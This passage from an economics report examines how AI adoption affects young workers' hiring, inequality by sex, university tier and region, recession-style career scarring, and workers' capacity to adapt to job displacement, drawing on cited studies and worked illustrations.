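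Companies mostly train the people they already employ. In the New York Fed's 2026 survey of firms in its region, retraining staff was the most common way firms adjusted their workforce to AI. This may protect existing workers' jobs, but outsiders get the training only after they are hired. Some American colleges are trying to give students that experience earlier by arranging internships and teaching AI tools. Hollingsworth and Forster report that, according to the colleges, most graduates eventually find jobs, increasingly at smaller firms that want help working out what to do with AI.

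### Testing short courses

None of these studies shows whether a short course can get someone without technical training into an AI-adjacent role. A trial could do so if a provider had more applicants than places. Researchers would recruit people without a technical degree or experience in technology and randomly assign them to one of three groups:

- a short AI course with a certificate
- the same course followed by a supervised project for a real employer
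- no course until the trial is over

Comparing the first two groups would show whether people need evidence of work as well as a certificate. Researchers would follow everyone for at least three years through wage and tax records, and ask them about their job titles and duties, since official records don't identify AI-adjacent roles. They would have to count everyone who started the course, including those who dropped out.

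If 10% of people without the course found such a role and the course raised this to 15%, the trial would need about 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the course raised it only to 12%, the trial would need about 3,800 in each group.

A positive result could overstate how much the course increases hiring overall if the people who took it got jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants. To test for this, researchers could offer the course to most applicants in some cities and only a few in others, then compare how untrained applicants fared in each. If untrained applicants did worse where more people had trained, the course would partly be shifting jobs from them to trained applicants.

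## Effects on inequality between people, groups and places

Both training and AI can help one applicant at another's expense. Whether inequality grows as a result depends on whether one measures pay differences among people doing the same job, the gap between people who get the job and those who don't, or the division of a firm's income between its workers and owners.

### Three gaps that can move apart

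A hypothetical insurer employs ten graduates as claims analysts and sells their work for $700,000 a year. Five earn $40,000, and the other five, who work faster, earn $60,000. The insurer then starts paying $50,000 a year for an AI tool that helps the slower analysts most, so six people can now do all the work. It pays three of them $54,000 and three $60,000. The other four graduates take shop jobs at $30,000.

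| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Highest pay divided by lowest, among the insurer's analysts | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Highest pay divided by lowest, among all ten graduates | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Average pay of all ten graduates | $50,000 | $46,200 |
| Wages as a share of the insurer's sales | 71% | 49% |

A study of only the insurer's staff would correctly find that AI had made pay more equal, but among all ten graduates, pay has become less equal and lower on average. After paying for wages and the tool, the insurer keeps $308,000, up from $200,000.

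The outcome depends on demand. If cheaper claims handling brought in enough business to employ all ten graduates at the new rates, the wage bill would be $570,000, and each would earn at least as much as before. Wages would keep their old share of sales if sales rose by 14%, to $798,000. Competition could also force the insurer to cut its prices, which would give customers part of the gain.

In the real data, who got the jobs changed, but pay has barely responded to AI exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did find that starting pay rose modestly faster for older recruits in exposed jobs.

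There is much less evidence on inequality between workers and owners. Employment at Danish firms that adopted AI fell below its trend while wages did not change, so their wage bills probably fell below trend too, but we can learn little about labour's share from this without figures for the firms' output. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite research on American firms from 2010 to 2023 in which exposure to AI reduced the need for labour, but firms became more productive and expanded employment elsewhere, so total headcount changed little. If generative AI follows that pattern, workers as a group could be no worse off while beginners lose out.

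### Who has lost junior jobs

At every age, women work in occupations more exposed to AI than men do, so young women are at greater risk if exposed jobs keep shrinking. The size of the difference varies by source. The table shows the share of workers aged 22 to 25 who were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. The last column is a rough estimate of how that difference would affect total employment if exposed jobs shrank by 11% and other jobs grew by 10% for both sexes, as they did for the whole age group in ADP's records.

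| Source | Women | Men | Women's employment growth relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls | 65.8% | 50.8% | −3.2 points |
| American Community Survey | 41.4% | 34.0% | −1.6 points |
| Current Population Survey | 37.8% | 31.4% | −1.3 points |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found steeper average declines for young women than for young men, which they attribute to women's greater concentration in shrinking, highly exposed occupations. In the most exposed fifth, customer service is one of the largest occupations for both sexes, but men are otherwise more likely to be software developers and women to be accountants or human-resources specialists. Public attention has gone mostly to young programmers, so it may have missed much of the loss among women. But ADP's customers employ unusually many people in exposed work, especially women, and the two national surveys suggest a disadvantage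 for women about half as large.

In occupations with few graduates, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that experience may protect non-graduates less. This may be because a receptionist with six years' experience still does many of the same tasks as when she started, while an accountant with that much experience has usually moved on to harder ones. However, the comparison groups workers by occupation, not by their own education, so it also counts graduates who work as receptionists.

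At American firms that adopted AI, the fall in junior employment also varied with the university that juniors had attended. Hosseini and Lichtinger had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rate universities from 1 (globally elite) to 5 (minimally selective or unaccredited), then estimated the fall for each tier. It was steepest for tier 3 (strong national and regional universities), significant for tiers 2 and 4, and smallest for tiers 1 and 5.

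| University tier | Average predicted salary of juniors, 2022 | Average AI exposure of their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $85,896 | 0.52 |
| 2 | $71,430 | 0.46 |
| 3 | $64,042 | 0.43 |
| 4 | $59,885 | 0.41 |
| 5 | $52,251 | 0.39 |

Exposure can help explain why juniors from tiers 4 and 5 lost less than those from tier 3, because they work in less exposed jobs. But it can't explain why elite graduates also lost less, since their jobs are the most exposed. Employers may think these graduates are worth hiring even when AI can do their first tasks, perhaps because more of them become valuable senior employees. The gap between the top and the middle probably widened, while the gap between the middle and the bottom narrowed. The ratings and salaries are estimates, so the order of the tiers is more reliable than the exact figures.

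The decline also varied by region. The table shows the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds from November 2022 to June 2026 in ADP's records. The figures for the least exposed fifth come from subtracting the published gap, so they are approximate.

| Region | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | −21% | +5% | −26 points |
| Northeast | −13% | +13% | −26 points |
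| South | −7% | +9% | −16 points |
| Midwest | −9% | +5% | −14 points |

The West and the Northeast have the same gap for different reasons. In the West, most of it comes from a decline among young people in jobs exposed to AI. In the Northeast, half of it comes from growth in the jobs AI affects least, so young people there had more alternatives. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, the difference between any two regions could be due to chance. The end of the technology hiring boom may also have enlarged the West's decline.

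All these breakdowns divide a national decline that is itself disputed, and Brookings considers claims about harm to particular groups premature. It also warns of "narrator's bias", which arises because the researchers and journalists who describe AI's effects can easily see how AI threatens their own jobs. That bias could draw attention to graduates and away from clerks.

### The cost of a bad start

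A graduate who misses out on an office job may earn less for years afterward. The best evidence comes from people who left education during recessions. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, used Canadian records that link male graduates to their employers over more than 20 years. When unemployment was 5 percentage points higher at graduation, earnings started about 9% lower. Half of that gap closed within five years and all of it within ten. The graduates lost about 5% of what they would have earned in their first ten years.

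The least advantaged graduates, those whose college and subject predicted the lowest earnings, lost 8% of their earnings over the ten years. This was almost twice the loss of the typical graduate and more than four times that of graduates with the highest predicted earnings. The top group caught up within two to four years, mostly by moving to better employers, while the bottom group stayed at lower-paying firms. Working for worse employers accounted for up to 40–50% of the lasting losses.

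*Unlucky Cohorts* (Schwandt and von Wachter, 2018) studied everyone who entered the US labour market between 1976 and 2015, not only graduates. It estimates that a moderate recession, which raises unemployment by three percentage points, costs an entrant about 60% of one year's earnings, spread over ten years. The losses were especially large for non-white entrants and people who had not finished high school. Food assistance and other public support made up only part of the loss.

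The harm may also return in middle age. *Life-Cycle Impacts of Graduating in a Recession* (Schwandt and von Wachter, 2023) followed people who had started work around the deep recession of 1982. Their earnings recovered by their mid-30s but were lower again by their mid-40s, and they had higher rates of divorce and mortality in middle age. The study estimates that the 1982 cohort, which faced unemployment 3.9 percentage points higher, would lose six to nine months of life expectancy if the effect on mortality lasted. Schwandt's *Recession Graduates* puts the midlife loss of earnings at about 1% for each extra point of unemployment at graduation. It also calls the average effects "comparatively small" and notes that a year or two of extra schooling is still highly valuable to someone who graduates in a recession.

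Initial earnings losses among today's graduates from exposed subjects look at least as large as those in the recession studies. *Graduating Into Disruption* found that the initial earnings of the most exposed American graduates fell by 13%, compared with 9% in the Canadian study. If that loss faded at the Canadian rate, it would cost them about 7% of their earnings over ten years (13 × 5 ÷ 9). This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the comparison with recessions could overstate or understate the loss.

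Evidence from past recessions could make the outlook for graduates seem too good. Recessions end, and graduates then recover largely by moving to better firms. If AI has permanently reduced the number of junior posts at those firms, fewer such moves will be available. Oreopoulos and his co-authors also built a model in which searching for a new job becomes harder with age, as people marry and buy homes, and some less skilled workers stop looking before they have caught up. A ten-year hiring slump would leave many more people in that position than a two-year one.

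But the comparison with recessions could also make the future look too bad. In a recession nearly every kind of employer cuts back, whereas young people's employment in occupations less exposed to AI has recently grown. A graduate who can't become an analyst may find a reasonable job in another occupation. The recession studies also measure temporary differences between places, so they can't show the effects of a lasting change that reaches every region.

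Support for young people is weak. Unemployment insurance in the United States requires a work history, so someone who has never had a job usually gets nothing. Schwandt suggests a similar programme for new entrants that would provide money, counselling and something constructive to do while they look for work.

### Which exposed workers could adapt

For people who already have an exposed job, the question is how well they would cope with losing it. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of the American workforce. It combines four measures:

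- the typical worker's savings and other liquid wealth, minus unsecured debt
- how similar the job's skills are to those of other jobs, with more weight on occupations that are expected to grow
- how densely populated with jobs the areas are where people in the occupation work
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

An index of adaptive capacity ranks occupations from 0 to 100, using an equally weighted average of measures put on a common scale. The ranking has a correlation of 0.5 with the beta score for AI exposure from Eloundou and colleagues, so more exposed workers tend to be better placed to change jobs. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million have above-average adaptive capacity, while 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter on that measure.

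| Occupation | Exposure (beta) | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 0.59 | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks | 0.50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 0.62 | 23 | 831,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 0.50 | 99 | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 0.60 | 100 | 385,000 |

Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that 86% of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers are women. The first three occupations account for about five million of the 6.1 million. A marketing manager and a secretary have almost the same exposure score, so a study of exposure alone would treat them as equally at risk.

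The vulnerable workers are spread across the country. They make up 3.9% of employment in the average American metropolitan area, and between 3.1% and 5.2% in nine out of ten areas. The share is highest in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and governments employ many clerks. It is low in San Jose (2.9%) and Seattle (3.1%). So secretaries would struggle most in different places from those where young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen most. Brookings finds it encouraging that clerical work is so widely spread, because a displaced clerk may find other work nearby. The effects of competition from Chinese imports, by contrast, were concentrated in particular towns, and some of them suffered lasting damage.

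The 6.1 million figure depends on the method used. In the version of the study in the book *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which covers 300 occupations, Manning and Aguirre count only 3.3 million vulnerable workers. In both versions, professionals are generally well placed and clerical workers badly placed.

Manning and Aguirre's index is a poor guide to beginners' circumstances. It gives financial analysts a score of 99 partly because the typical analyst has substantial savings, which a 22-year-old who fails to become an analyst does not have. Workers over 55 are the only age group whose share lowers an occupation's score, although Manning and Aguirre cite evidence that job loss harms both the youngest and the oldest workers more than those in between. They chose the older group because the research on it is better established.

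The index also relies on studies of people who lost their jobs while similar jobs survived. A bookkeeper's skills may transfer easily to payroll work, but that doesn't help if the same software does both jobs. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that when AI affects many related occupations at once, the number of jobs available may matter more than a worker's savings or skills.

### Who uses AI at work

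If AI makes its users more productive, people who use it more could end up earning more. The share of American workers using language models rose from 30% in December 2024 to 38% a year later, according to surveys cited by Manning and Aguirre. Between 84% and 97% of programmers used AI, compared with 22% of people in public service. Exposure scores are highest in well-paid occupations that require education beyond high school, so the people with the most opportunity to use AI already earn more than average.

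Exposure is an imperfect guide to actual use, however. Manning and Aguirre report a correlation of about 0.67 between the two, so exposure accounts for less than half of the variation in use between occupations (0.67² = 0.45). In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured use directly by linking a nationally representative American survey to detailed occupations and tasks. They also found that exposure scores only partly explain use.

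Women's jobs are more exposed to AI than men's, but the heaviest known users of AI are programmers, and software development is among the largest exposed occupations for men but not for women. Women could therefore face more of the risk while getting less of the benefit. Occupational averages can't confirm this, because they don't show whether women and men in the same job use AI equally.

Comparisons between countries mostly count firms instead of workers. Denmark, where businesses use AI more than anywhere else in the European Union, has seen no clear loss for young people as a group. But it is rich and has a strong safety net, so its results may not apply to countries that have neither.

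### Arguments for narrowing and for widening

AI could reduce inequality, since beginners and less-educated people gained most from it in some experiments. If they can then compete for skilled work, wages could become more equal, as in Althoff and Reichardt's model. Earlier waves of automation displaced people doing routine work and raised demand for the highly skilled, as Hosseini and Lichtinger note, but AI threatens well-paid office work more than cleaning or construction. There is already some sign of this in Frank and colleagues' finding that the pay premium for first jobs in exposed occupations is shrinking. That narrows the gap between young office workers and other young people, but by making the office workers worse off.

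AI may widen inequality through hiring, because a tool that makes a weak analyst nearly as good as a strong one doesn't help someone whom no firm employs as an analyst. So far, the losses have fallen on young people while their older colleagues have kept their jobs, and more on graduates of middling universities than on those of elite ones. If firms maintain output with fewer staff, owners and AI suppliers may get much of the gain. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite an estimate that earlier automation explains a large share of the rise in American wage inequality since 1980. The IMF's finding of a squeezed middle also suggests that AI could widen inequality.

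Both arguments can be right, because they concern different groups. Current evidence suggests that AI may be narrowing the gap between office work and other work for young people, while widening the gap between people who start an office career and people who trained for one but can't start it. The evidence for the second effect is more direct, but how much of it AI caused is still disputed.

To decide between them, researchers would need to measure the earnings of everyone who finished a given course, including those with none, five and ten years later. If inequality were widening, the gap between the highest and lowest earners in each class would grow, even if pay within each job became more equal. Breaking the results down by sex and university would show whether today's differences last. Researchers could use the Census Bureau's records of graduates, which already show the fall in initial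 earnings.

To see how AI affects the split between workers and owners, researchers can measure total pay, including bonuses and shares, as a proportion of the value a firm adds. If owners are taking most of the gain, that proportion should fall at firms that adopt AI, relative to similar firms that do not. Researchers would also need to check prices, since a firm's profits would not rise if it passed its savings on to customers.
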